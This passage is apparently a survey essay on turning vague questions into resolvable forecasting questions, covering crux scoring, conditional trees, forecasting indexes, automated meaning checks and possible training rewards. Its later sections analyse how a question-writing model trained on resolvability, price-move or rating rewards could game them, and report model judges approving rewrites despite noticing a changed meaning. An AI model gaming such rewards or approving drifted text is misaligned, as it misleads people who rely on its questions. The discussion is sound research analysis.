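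Stricter wording also did badly in a market on whether the Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. An announcement on November 12 that the group would return moved the price sharply. Llama 3.3 70B's crux was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans, and it scored 0.502 bits. Gemini 3.1 Pro's crux was whether anyone would officially announce a new group activity, such as a release or a concert. No such announcement came by the deadline, and the crux scored 0.0007 bits.

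### What a price move leaves out

A crux's answer affects its score only by determining when the crux counts as resolved. The score then depends on the market's price around that time. Llama's loosely worded crux scored as well as more careful ones because it resolved on the same day. A crux can also get credit for unrelated news that arrives within the same 48 hours. Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is one reason why a single crux's score is weak evidence of its VOI.

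The method probably undervalues cruxes that resolve no. Almost two thirds of the cruxes resolved no because the event hadn't happened by the deadline. If a country is supposed to free its jailed journalists by the end of the month, traders move the price gradually as the days pass without a release, and the 48 hours around the deadline include only the end of that movement.

More importantly for the editor, all 293 markets were on questions that were already precise. Polymarket had written criteria for each, so the price measured belief about whether those criteria would be met. There is no such price for "Will the government crack down on the press?" If she used the price of a market on jailed journalists, she would find out which cruxes help predict how many will be in jail. Newspaper sales would then look almost useless as a crux, because they barely help traders predict that number.

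For a vague question, the probabilities have to come from people or models that judge the question as asked. A model's account of what its judgment depends on is a poor guide. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times from scouting reports. A program then compared the forecasts in pairs and extracted the factual questions on which they disagreed. Separately, the model predicted from the same reports what those questions would be. For one game, it predicted that the forecasts would disagree about free throws, but they disagreed about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

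The researchers put cruxes with the same meaning into groups and counted how many groups contained both a predicted crux and an actual one. Only 13.4% did, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels at random. On 15 Metaculus questions the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%, although there the forecasts drew on web searches that the predicting model hadn't seen. The result held under three definitions of "the same crux":

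- both cruxes concern the same point of disagreement;
- the answer to one would necessarily settle the other;
- settling either would end the same dispute between two forecasts.

Asking the model for more specific cruxes didn't increase the overlap. Reber and colleagues used mostly small models. They also counted every crux equally, so the missed ones may not have mattered much to the forecasts. Still, an editor who wants to know what a model's forecast of a crackdown depends on should have it make several forecasts and compare them, instead of asking it for a list of cruxes.

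### Using several questions

No single question covers everything the editor means by a crackdown, but a second question can cover part of what the first misses. In 8 of the 10 futures where the jail count resolves no despite a crackdown, friendly businessmen buy the newspapers. Suppose the editor also asks whether any of the three largest newspapers will be sold to an owner with government contracts. For simplicity, assume that such a sale happens in those 8 futures, in 2 others without a crackdown, and never in a future where the jail count resolves yes.

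| Outcome | Futures out of 100 | Crackdowns among them |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten in jail | 36 | 30 |
| Fewer than ten in jail, newspaper sold | 10 | 8 |
| Neither | 54 | 2 |

The two answers together provide 0.54 bits of information, compared with 0.34 for the jail count alone. On its own, the question about sales provides 0.05 bits, because sales are rare and most crackdowns happen without one. It adds 0.20 bits to the jail count because it is informative in the cases where the jail count fails. Anyone who scored candidate questions individually and kept the best few would probably have discarded it.

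### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has a method for finding such questions by interviewing experts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. Each set of answers forms a conditional tree, in which every branch shows how the probability of extinction would change if the events on it happened.

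Most of the experts' suggestions were too vague to resolve, so a team at the institute turned them into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question. They later spent about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set, estimating how likely the event was and how much it would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues report each question's VOI as a share of the most anyone could learn, which makes it easier to compare people with very different starting probabilities.

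Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site. The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the world responding ineffectively, would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms. The platforms also barely covered some of the experts' concerns, and existing questions fully or mostly captured only two of 31 suggestions about whether AI systems would share human goals.

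The comparison favors the interviews, since the platforms' questions were chosen for their popularity and weren't written to inform about extinction. The ratings were also noisy. The question that eventually scored highest had failed the quick screening, and the researchers added it back later. The ratings record how much people expect to change their minds, and it will take until at least 2030 to see whether they do.

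How informative a question is also depends on who is asking. One question was whether, in 2070, the world would still lack an advanced AI system that shares human goals. A group of experts who put the risk of extinction at about 17% on average expected the answer to remove 14.7% of their uncertainty. The superforecasters, who put the risk at about 0.25%, expected it to remove 0.4% of theirs. These averages come from at most six experts and eight superforecasters, but they show why the editor shouldn't adopt someone else's list of cruxes without checking that she would react to the answers the same way.

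### Where drift re-enters

Turning an expert's suggestion into a precise question can change its meaning. McCaslin and colleagues required their writers to preserve the suggestion's intent, but also to raise the question's VOI by moving thresholds or dropping conditions that made the outcome too predictable. These goals can conflict, and some of the published questions clearly differ in meaning from the original suggestions.

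One expert worried about an event in which AI locks many people out of some important area of administration, causes significant harm and meets an inadequate response. The finished question resolves yes if AI systems do any one of five things by 2030, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. It doesn't require an inadequate response, so it would resolve yes even if a country noticed the problem, switched the system off and compensated everyone. Both superforecasters and experts rated this question the most informative of those resolving by 2030, but they were rating the finished version, which leaves out part of the expert's original concern.

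Another expert suggested AI systems that independently buy goods or services worth more than $1 million a year. The final version can resolve yes if products that make such purchases earn at least $10 billion in revenue. The original threshold was perhaps too certain to be met, but meeting the new one would mean the economy had been transformed.

As a precaution, the institute had writers draft several versions of each question and note cases in which each would give a false yes or a false no. The interviewer had the final say, and the interviewee could comment on the result. This took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models for parts of it.

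Models can write the subquestions. In the experiment by Bosse and colleagues, splitting a question improved forecasts a little. The prompt stated that the forecasters of the subquestions would not know the main question, so each subquestion needed its own background and criteria. The model that gave the final probability saw the subquestions and the main question together, and could give less weight to a subquestion that had drifted from the main question. A reader who receives only the answers to the subquestions can't do this.

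### Issue decomposition

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a public forecasting site, uses a chart to keep track of the broad question. Its *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes the method, which the company Cultivate Labs developed from techniques used by US intelligence analysts. The chart has a strategic issue at the top, which is usually too broad to forecast. Drivers that directly influence the issue go below it and are sometimes split into sub-drivers. Signals, the specific events or numbers that forecasters can predict, go at the bottom.

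The editor's chart might have four drivers: prosecutions, new laws, ownership and money. The jail count would be a signal for prosecutions, the licensing law for new laws, and the sale of a large newspaper for ownership. Money, which a government can use against critical papers by depriving them of advertising, would have no signal. This gap would be obvious on the chart but easy to overlook in a list of three well-written questions.

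After the forecasts come in, managers, analysts and subject experts judge how they fit together. The RAND Forecasting Initiative calls this recomposition, and the result can be a dashboard, a written report or a single index. The method doesn't require anyone to calculate how informative a signal is, so a badly chosen driver can shape the conclusion without being detected. But the people doing the recomposition can account for combinations that nobody would have built into a formula, such as a year with few arrests because the government had already bought the newspapers.

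### Metaculus' indexes

An index replaces most of that judgment with a weighted average. Metaculus introduced its indexes for questions such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030, and credits both conditional trees and issue decomposition as influences. To make an index, a person or group chooses a set of forecasting questions and gives each a weight based on how informative they think it is compared with the others. The weight also reflects whether a yes should push the index up or down. Metaculus then combines the current forecasts into a number between −100 and 100.

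Authors can base the weights on VOI, but Metaculus says the weights can also be completely "vibes-based". This makes an index much quicker to produce than a conditional tree, and nobody has to define the broad question strictly or estimate how each answer would change their view of it.

The questions in Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* came from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before. They then debated the suggestions and each distributed ten points among them, which left eight questions. Two tied for first place, one about laws requiring AI companies to follow their own safety policies, submit to audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents. The index therefore measures what the participants meant by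 readiness. Metaculus invites readers to say which factors are missing and which weights are wrong.

By July 2026, Metaculus had three indexes. The largest, with 40 questions, concerns threats to democracy in the United States. According to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, Metaculus created it with Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor democratic norms. Many of its questions are very specific, such as whether a cabinet agency will award a benefit of $100 million after a related payment of $1 million to a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* identifies "question selector bias" as a remaining risk, since the index depends on whether Bright Line Watch is as nonpartisan as it says it is. A slanted selection could make the index misleading even if forecasters predicted all 40 questions perfectly.

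Averaging can change the meaning even if the author is fair. Suppose the editor builds an index that runs from −100, when no sign of a crackdown appeared, to 100, when every sign did. She gives the jail count 5 points, the licensing law 3 and the newspaper sale 2. In a year when the government's friends buy the newspapers and nothing else happens, the index ends at (2 − 5 − 3)/10 × 100 = −60. That looks like a fairly good year for the press, but she would say there had been a crackdown. A government needs only one effective method, but in a weighted average the methods it didn't use count as evidence of restraint. In the earlier example with two questions, counting either ten jailed journalists or a newspaper sale as a crackdown would match her answer in 90 futures out of 100.

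Bright Line Watch can check its own index for such problems. One question on its list, which it keeps out of the index, is how its experts will rate American democracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), which surveyed 568 political scientists, reports that the experts' rating rose from 57 to 60 in July 2026. If the index showed a growing threat while the experts' rating kept rising, the 40 questions or their weights would probably have left out something that the experts consider part of democracy.

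## Whether models notice that a rewrite changed the meaning

Bright Line Watch can survey hundreds of political scientists to check whether its index still measures what they mean by democracy. A program that converts thousands of questions needs a less laborious meaning check, which is any test of whether a rewrite means the same as its source. The program can compare the two texts numerically, ask a language model whether they mean the same thing, translate the rewrite back, or look for a situation in which only one version is true.

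### Similarity scores

The check that takes the least effort uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts about similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists and equals 1 when they are identical. A pipeline can then approve every rewrite whose similarity to the original question is above a threshold, without anyone reading it.

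These scores often miss a reversal of meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which score as highly similar. Embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and a claim and its denial tend to appear in the same contexts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses a sentence saying that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gives 0.98. A check that accepts rewrites scoring above 0.97 would therefore accept the negation and reject the harmless change of emphasis.

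Embeddings do contain some information about negation, however. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people usually negate a sentence by adding or swapping a word, but restate it faithfully by replacing many words. A simple comparison of reversals with restatements therefore also compares small edits with large ones, and in all 180 such cases the reversal changed the embedding less. When the test accounted for word overlap, the reversal changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. A working pipeline can't control the overlap, so a high similarity score may only mean that few words changed.

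For the editor's question about country A, the scores could mislead in both directions. Asking about fifty jailed journalists instead of ten changes only one word, so the altered question might still score high. CruxBench's cruxes included nearly identical texts with different thresholds and different outcomes. A faithful rewrite might score low because it shares few words with "crack down on the press" and consists largely of dates and sources.

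### Asking a model for a verdict

A language model that reads both texts should be more sensitive to a single word. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested this with 80 short English passages, each with one planted change. In 40 passages, the change affected how possible or necessary something was, such as "may" becoming "will". Another 29 changed a frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" to "all streams". The other 11 changed the precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent would fit only the original claim.

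Four models judged each altered passage against its original under three conditions:

- **Bare:** the passage contained only the planted change.
- **Rewritten:** a model had reworded every other sentence but kept the altered sentence word for word.
- **Rewritten, with a checklist:** the passages were the same rewrites, but the instructions told the judge to check every claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and to reject any added or dropped claim or change in certainty.

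The judges should have rejected every passage. The table shows how often they wrongly approved one. The last two columns show how many percentage points this rate rose under rewriting and fell with the checklist, counting only passages with a usable verdict in both conditions.

| Judge | Bare | Rewritten | With checklist | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
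| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

GLM caught every bare edit but missed almost a quarter of the same edits once the surrounding prose had changed. No judge approved a bare edit and then rejected the rewrite.

The judges sometimes noticed the change and approved it anyway. One original passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted edit changed "often" to "always". DeepSeek rejected the bare version but approved the rewrite, even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the rewrite and cited that shift. The judges therefore failed partly because of the standard they applied. Under the basic instructions, they only had to decide whether a passage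 preserved the meaning, which a judge can reasonably take to mean the overall message.

The checklist may also have made the judges too strict. The only acceptable texts in the test were copies that differed only in a heading, and GLM rejected 8 of these 77 copies when it had the checklist. Kaliutau included no faithful paraphrases, so we don't know how many of those the checklist would have blocked. In a separate review of 24 rewrites, 20 seemed to have changed in some way beyond the planted edit. Some of the rejections with the checklist may have been for those other changes. The other changes also make the false approvals more worrying, since many of the approved passages probably contained a second change in meaning besides the planted one.

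The results also call for caution because a single annotator chose the passages and decided that each edit changed the meaning. The judges were small or low-cost models, and stronger ones might do much better. Of 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing, and only three of the eight comparisons met the standards Kaliutau had set in advance for completeness and for the control texts. Still, the missing verdicts could not have changed the direction of any of the eight differences.

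None of the texts was a forecasting question, but the rewritten passages resemble the editor's case more than the bare ones do, because operationalizing a question changes nearly every word. Suppose 30 of 100 conversions have drifted in meaning and a judge approves all 70 faithful ones. If the judge wrongly approved drifted conversions as often as DeepSeek did with rewrites, it would also approve about 23 of the 30. About a quarter of the approved conversions would then have drifted, compared with 30% before the check. At Qwen's rate, 13% would have drifted.

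Kaliutau's checklist would not help the editor in its current form. Every resolvable version of a vague question adds a date, a source and a rule, so a judge that rejected all additions would reject the jail count and any better question too. The judge would be more useful if it listed the changes and let the editor decide which to accept.

### Translating into logic and back

Researchers have studied these failures most precisely in autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean, whose proofs a computer can check. Lean rejects badly formed statements but accepts well-formed ones that mean something other than what the mathematician wrote.

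Models have trouble judging such translations too, especially in specialized subjects. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) labeled 200 formalizations of graduate-level mathematics as right or wrong. The smaller version of CriticLean, a model built to judge formalizations, had been 84% accurate on an easier benchmark. On the theorems, examples and exercises in *MathAtlas*, CriticLean was 56% accurate, which is little better than guessing. GPT-5.2 was 80% accurate on them, but its prompt included examples from the same collection, which may explain part of its lead.

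The alternative is to translate the result back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 227 rules from Texas law, of which 150 were about traffic and 77 about hunting, fishing and wildlife. The round trip has three steps, and the model keeps no memory from one to the next:

1. The model translates the rule into a logical formula.
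2. It translates the formula back into English, without seeing the rule.
3. It translates that English into a second formula, without seeing the first.

A solver, a program that searches for situations satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for a situation in which the two formulas disagree. If none exists, they are equivalent. Suppose the first formula requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless a barrier divides the road, and the second omits the exception. The solver would find a driver who passes a stopped bus on a divided road, which is legal under the first formula and illegal under the second.

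When the formulas differ, a model diagnoses which step went wrong first, and the program redoes that step and any later ones, up to three times. With Claude Opus 4.6, this raised the share of traffic rules with equivalent formulas from 45% to 85%. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 61% to 83%, and to 91% when Claude made the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 had picked the first step in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules, largely because it was instructed to check that step first.

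Amrollahi and colleagues also tested whether equivalence was a sign of faithfulness. A separate small model compared each original rule with the English from the second step, and they counted a rule as drifted if this model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. After repair, 31% of the rules without equivalent formulas had drifted (23 of 75), compared with 15% of those with equivalent formulas (57 of 378), counting each rule once for each translating model. Before repair, the figures were 24% and 15%.

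Equivalence can't guarantee faithfulness, because the solver isn't given the original rule. If the first translation omits a condition, an accurate description of that formula will omit it too, and accurately translating the description back will reproduce the same wrong formula, so the check will pass. Equivalence probably predicts faithfulness because a rule that is hard to translate in one direction tends to be hard in the other. The 26 rules that no repair method fixed often had nested conditions, exceptions, or thresholds that depended on another quantity.

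The human evaluation was too small to settle how useful the check is. An author with training in formal methods read 25 rules and their first formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 rules that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had a detail wrong. This difference could easily be due to chance. The 8 faithful rules that failed were false alarms, which can happen because a mistake in the second or third step can also make the round trip fail.

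The jail count shows how an unfaithful conversion can pass a round-trip check. One model turns the editor's question into a rule about ten journalists in jail on December 1. Another describes that rule in English, and a third converts the description back into the same rule. The rule comes back unchanged whether or not ten jailed journalists amount to a crackdown, so the check can detect a change in meaning only if someone compares the description with the editor's own words.

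### Testing what follows from a statement

Two statements can also be compared by their consequences. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, attains its maximum. This means that there is a point whose value is at least as high as every other point's. If a formalizer swaps the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", the statement becomes that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high. That is true of any function, because the two points can be the same. Lean accepts the swapped version and a prover can easily prove it, even though it isn't the original theorem.

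The method tests a formalization with probes, which are statements that should either follow from the original or imply it. To aim the probes at likely mistakes, a program introduces an error into a copy of the original, for example by dropping a condition. A model then looks for statements that follow from the original but not from the faulty copy. An automatic prover tries to establish how the formalization relates to each probe.

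Mohammad and Sheikh compared this method with simpler checks on DriftBench, their collection of correct and deliberately faulty formalizations. The table shows the share of faulty ones each check caught while wrongly flagging at most about 3% of the correct ones.

| Check | Faulty statements caught |
|---|---|
| Lean rejects the statement | 11.4% |
| The prover can't prove the statement | 41.2% |
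| Translate back into English and compare | 58.9% |
| Ask a model to judge | 63.3% |
| General probes | 83.2% |
| Probes aimed at likely mistakes | 89.6% |

These numbers deserve little trust. The paper's abstract gives 41.2% as the rate for Lean's own check, but the results section gives it as the rate for provability. The categories in DriftBench add up to 2,132 statements, but the stated total is 2,183. The method is supposed to test both what follows from a candidate and what the candidate follows from, but the published algorithm tests only what follows from it.

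The definition of faithfulness has a more serious problem. Mohammad and Sheikh call a formalization faithful if one can prove that it is true exactly when an accepted version is true. But this can be proved for any two theorems, since both are true. The swapped statement about maximum values, which the paper gives as an example of an unfaithful formalization, would therefore count as faithful. A perfect prover could use the probes to tell theorems from false statements, but not to tell one theorem from another. The method can tell theorems apart only because its prover stops after 30 seconds.

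The benchmark also favors the method, because fixed rules produced both the faulty statements and the twins behind the probes, using the same four types of mistake. A better test used 384 formalizations written by a model and labeled by two experts. The probe method's agreement with the experts was 0.77, a model judge's was 0.58, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that probes help with mistakes that weren't planted deliberately, but the result comes from the same paper and needs replication.

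Mathematicians already use simpler tests of this kind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 2,144 of which are small tests of the definitions. One faulty definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, every polynomial has infinitely many coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and zero is even, so no polynomial could qualify. A test on x + 1 would have revealed the error.

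The collection's maintainers also run automatic provers on the open problems and inspect any proof or disproof, most of which reveal a misstatement. They have corrected 291 misstatements. Of these, 48% misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition, and 35% overlooked how Lean represents something. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics approve every contribution, but a later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful.

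### A proof of the wrong problem

Comparing a formal statement with its source can't reveal a mistake in the source. In November 2025, Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, proved Problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The system worked from a statement in the *Formal Conjectures* collection that contained an unintended extra condition, but the proof didn't rely on that condition.

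In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard first asked for someone to confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the AI system Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed. But Erdős had posed two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two fairly obscure collections published in 1997. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version in the original 1996 paper.

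According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key condition, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found the proof within hours. Bloom thought Erdős might have written the problem down wrong, but called this speculation. He noted that the 1996 paper didn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

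A meaning check would have correctly approved the formal statement, because the statement matched the published text. The proof revealed the difference between the two versions. Similarly, the editor might type "Will the government close any newspapers?" when she is concerned about the press as a whole. A program could convert that question perfectly and still answer one she didn't mean to ask.

Misstated problems are also likely to be overrepresented among solved ones. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of models on conjectures about number sequences, notes that faulty formalizations are probably easier to resolve. If 50 of 1,000 open problems were misstated, and a prover could solve half of those but only 2% of the rest, it would solve 25 misstated problems and 19 correctly stated ones. More than half of its apparent successes would then be on the wrong problem. The actual share varies. Human reviewers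 found no faulty statements among 44 sequence conjectures that an earlier system resolved, while *h1* (2026) lists eight open targets that its prover settled, two of them only after someone corrected the statement.

### Applying the checks to forecasting questions

A formal statement has exact consequences, so a single counterexample shows that two statements differ. Resolution criteria come fairly close to this. Given a detailed description of next year in country A, a resolver can usually determine whether the question about the jail count resolves yes or no. But no resolver can derive the answer to "Will the government crack down on the press?" from the same description, because that answer depends on the editor's judgment.

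A model could predict her judgment, but the check would be only as good as the prediction. If the model that wrote the jail count overlooked newspaper sales, it might well leave them out again when describing possible futures. The omission would then go undetected, as an error from the first step does when a round trip preserves it. Using a different model for the check might help, as it did for diagnosis in the Texas experiment, although two models can miss the same thing.

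Logical equivalence is also the wrong standard for an operationalization. The jail count is 84% faithful, and even a much better question would have a different answer from the editor's question in at least one possible future. Even if a solver could compare each of them with the editor's question, it would reject both. The editor needs to know how often the answers would differ and in what circumstances, and a yes-or-no verdict on equivalence doesn't include that information.

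The search for a distinguishing case does carry over. A program can ask a model to describe a plausible future in which the two questions would have different answers, rather than ask whether they mean the same thing. If the model describes friendly businessmen buying the three largest newspapers, the editor can see that the jail count would miss something she cares about. She couldn't check a verdict of "same meaning" this way. If the model finds no such future, that is weaker evidence that the meanings match, since it may not have searched well.

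Developers can measure how well a model searches by planting known changes, as Kaliutau did. They could move a deadline from December to June and see whether the model describes arrests beginning in September. DriftBench shows the weakness of relying on this test alone, because developers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have already thought of.

Checking one phrase at a time also seems promising. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, argue that a single verdict on a whole statement doesn't show which parts correspond. Their benchmark contains 460 pairs of informal and formal statements with 4,982 links between individual phrases, each labeled for faithfulness under stated assumptions about the context. For the jail count, this method would pair "crack down" with "at least ten in jail", "the press" with the people the organization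 counts as journalists, and "next year" with "on December 1". The last pair is easy to overlook, but if the government jailed thirty reporters in February and released them all in November, the count would include none of them.

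## What a training signal for faithful conversion could reward

A meaning check that makes occasional errors can still be useful as a filter, because the model that writes the questions isn't trained to pass it. If developers use the same check as a reward, training makes any wording that passes more likely, including wording that passes by mistake.

The model would take a vague question with its context, such as the editor's message and her reason for asking, and output a resolvable question. This task has no answer key, because several quite different questions might serve the editor equally well, and one that suits her could fail the lawyer who used the same words. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't provide a key either. After a year, the editor could say whether an operationalization matched her answer in the one future that happened, but faithfulness is the probability of a match across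 many possible futures. If one model's conversions were 84% faithful and another's were 90% faithful, it would take about 250 resolved questions from each before the gap reached twice the typical error from chance.

### Training to answer and training to write

Most training in this field targets the model that answers the questions. Chandak and colleagues used their generated questions this way, as did *Future-as-Label* (2026), in which a trained model with 32 billion parameters forecast 293 Metaculus questions better than an untrained one with 235 billion. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) comes a little closer to real askers, because it trained a forecaster on questions that a model had been prompted to write as readers of about 800 web sources would naturally ask them. *FutureWorld* (2026) keeps only questions that are objectively resolvable,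 concern a meaningful outcome and are safe to publish. None of those filters checks whether a question matches what somebody wanted to know. A better forecaster would give the editor a better probability for the jail count, but the count would still not measure newspaper sales.

A few projects train the model that writes the questions, though for other purposes. *Ask-E* (2026) rewards a small model for writing questions of the right difficulty. A question earns 1 point if exactly one of two solver models answers it correctly, 0.2 if both do and −0.2 if neither does. The developers found that it helped to score questions that were too hard lower than those that were too easy, possibly because unclear questions tend to look too hard.

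*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reward that is highest when a solver succeeds half the time. Used alone, this reward can lead the writer to produce near-duplicates, so the paper adds a penalty for repetition. A forecasting writer trained with this kind of reward might learn to adjust the number of jailed journalists in its question until the forecast was 50%, whether or not the editor cared about that number.

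As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a system that trains a model to write forecasting questions faithful to a person's original question. Arguments for any particular reward therefore depend on reasoning and on results from related tasks.

### Expert examples and resolvability scores

The most direct approach is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples. Experts would write the examples by pairing vague questions with good operationalizations. At five hours per question, 1,000 examples would take them 5,000 hours.

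A model trained to copy expert questions would learn their features, such as named sources and year-end deadlines, more easily than the expert's reasons for choosing them. If the expert wrote "at least ten journalists", training would treat "eleven" and "fifty" as equally wrong, although "eleven" would hardly ever change the answer. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes the same weakness in a model trained to copy an expert's decisions, because its training counts an unnecessary question and a wrong answer alike as mismatches. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), supervised fine-tuning didn't improve a model's ability to write critical questions about research.

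A developer could easily produce training pairs by having a model take existing resolvable questions and write the vague question that each might have come from. But given a question about how many journalists are in jail, the model might write "Will press freedom get worse?", which covers much more. Training on such pairs would teach a model that a narrow question is a correct conversion of a broad one.

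Scores from verifiers like those of Bosse and colleagues take only computing time to produce, but they have a worse flaw as a reward. Suppose version A of a question resolves in 98% of futures and matches the asker in 70%, while version B resolves in 90% and matches in 92%. If resolving and matching are independent, the outcomes are as follows:

| Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Settled, with the asker's answer | 69% | 83% |
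| Settled, with the wrong answer | 29% | 7% |
| Annulled | 2% | 10% |

A reward for resolvability would favor A, which gives the asker a wrong answer four times as often as B. The rates may not be independent, since a question is probably hardest to settle in borderline futures. But even if all of B's annulments fell in futures where it would have matched the asker, B would still give a correct, settled answer in 82% of futures, compared with at most 70% for A.

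Training would also produce more extreme questions than A. "Will the official gazette publish an issue on December 31?" would almost certainly resolve. A relevance check would reject that question, but the reward would still favor the narrowest question that passed the check.

### Rewards for informative questions

CruxBench estimates value of information from price moves, which could also serve as a reward without human ratings. This would work only where a market exists on the larger question, so it would not work for the editor's vague question. Unrelated news would also determine much of the reward for any single crux, since even the best model's cruxes scored little more than twice as much as random moments.

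A model could learn to exploit that noise by asking, for example, whether the president will give the budget speech on March 3. The speech would almost certainly happen, and the question would get credit for anything announced in it. Even a perfect measure of information wouldn't reward faithfulness, since the jail count and its reverse would get the same score.

Research on question-asking games suggests that a model may also fail to make good use of the information it gets. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Battleship in which one player shoots at squares and asks yes-or-no questions about the hidden ships, and a partner who sees the board answers. They recorded 126 games between people, then had language models play under the same limits of 15 questions and 40 shots.

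Without training the models, the researchers had a model propose up to ten questions. A program then ran each question as code on many possible boards to calculate its expected information gain, the average fall in uncertainty about the board. Choosing the best question raised the gain by as much as 0.227 bits. The maximum possible gain was 0.531 bits because the calculation allowed for wrong answers. For Llama 4 Scout, a weak model, the share of useless questions fell from 18.5% to 0.2%.

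Yet the models' shooting barely improved, rising by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the two weaker models. Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 only when the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask. It then beat human players in 82% of comparisons. The model's questions had already been informative, but it hadn't used the answers to choose good moves. A model that learned everything the editor meant by a crackdown might similarly still write a poor question.

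In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on transcripts of a conventional program solving three kinds of puzzle. The program kept a probability for every possible hidden state, updated these probabilities after each answer and asked the question with the highest expected information gain. In one version, the transcripts contained only the questions and final decisions. In the other, the model also learned to write out the program's probabilities at each turn.

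When the model wrote down its beliefs, it fully decoded hidden circuits in 93% of cases, up from none. It guessed a secret word in 3.4 attempts instead of 32. In a film task, it picked a simulated user's favorite among 40 unseen films 34.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the model that had learned only the questions and decisions. That model's questions had gathered much of the needed information, but the model couldn't work out the recommendation from the answers. This suggests training a converter to write down what it thinks the asker counts as a yes before it writes the criteria.

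After Li and colleagues trained the model on two kinds of puzzle, it did no better on the third than before training. The teacher also needs a complete list of possible hidden states, which exists for 40 secret words but not for what an editor might mean. A developer could list the 144 ways of sharpening "crackdown" by the number and type of jailed journalists, and the program would efficiently find the right one among them, but the list would leave out crackdowns that involve selling a newspaper.

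### Ratings and what people do next

Askers could rate operationalizations directly, and developers could train a reward model on the ratings. But human ratings are expensive. *IntelliAsk* considered it too costly to have people judge 15,500 questions on three scales, and instead trained a reward model on a set of human preferences. Ratings from askers are even harder to collect, because only the askers can say what they meant.

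People rate what they can see, so the editor might prefer a version with a respected source and two paragraphs of careful definitions without noticing that it excludes newspaper sales. A model trained on her ratings would then learn to produce text that looks authoritative. Her rating would be more useful if she first saw a few scenarios in which the draft might go wrong.

Feedback can also come from what people do after seeing an answer. In *WeFair*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite search queries for short videos on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The model receives a query and the person's recent activity, then either adds detail to the query or leaves it unchanged.

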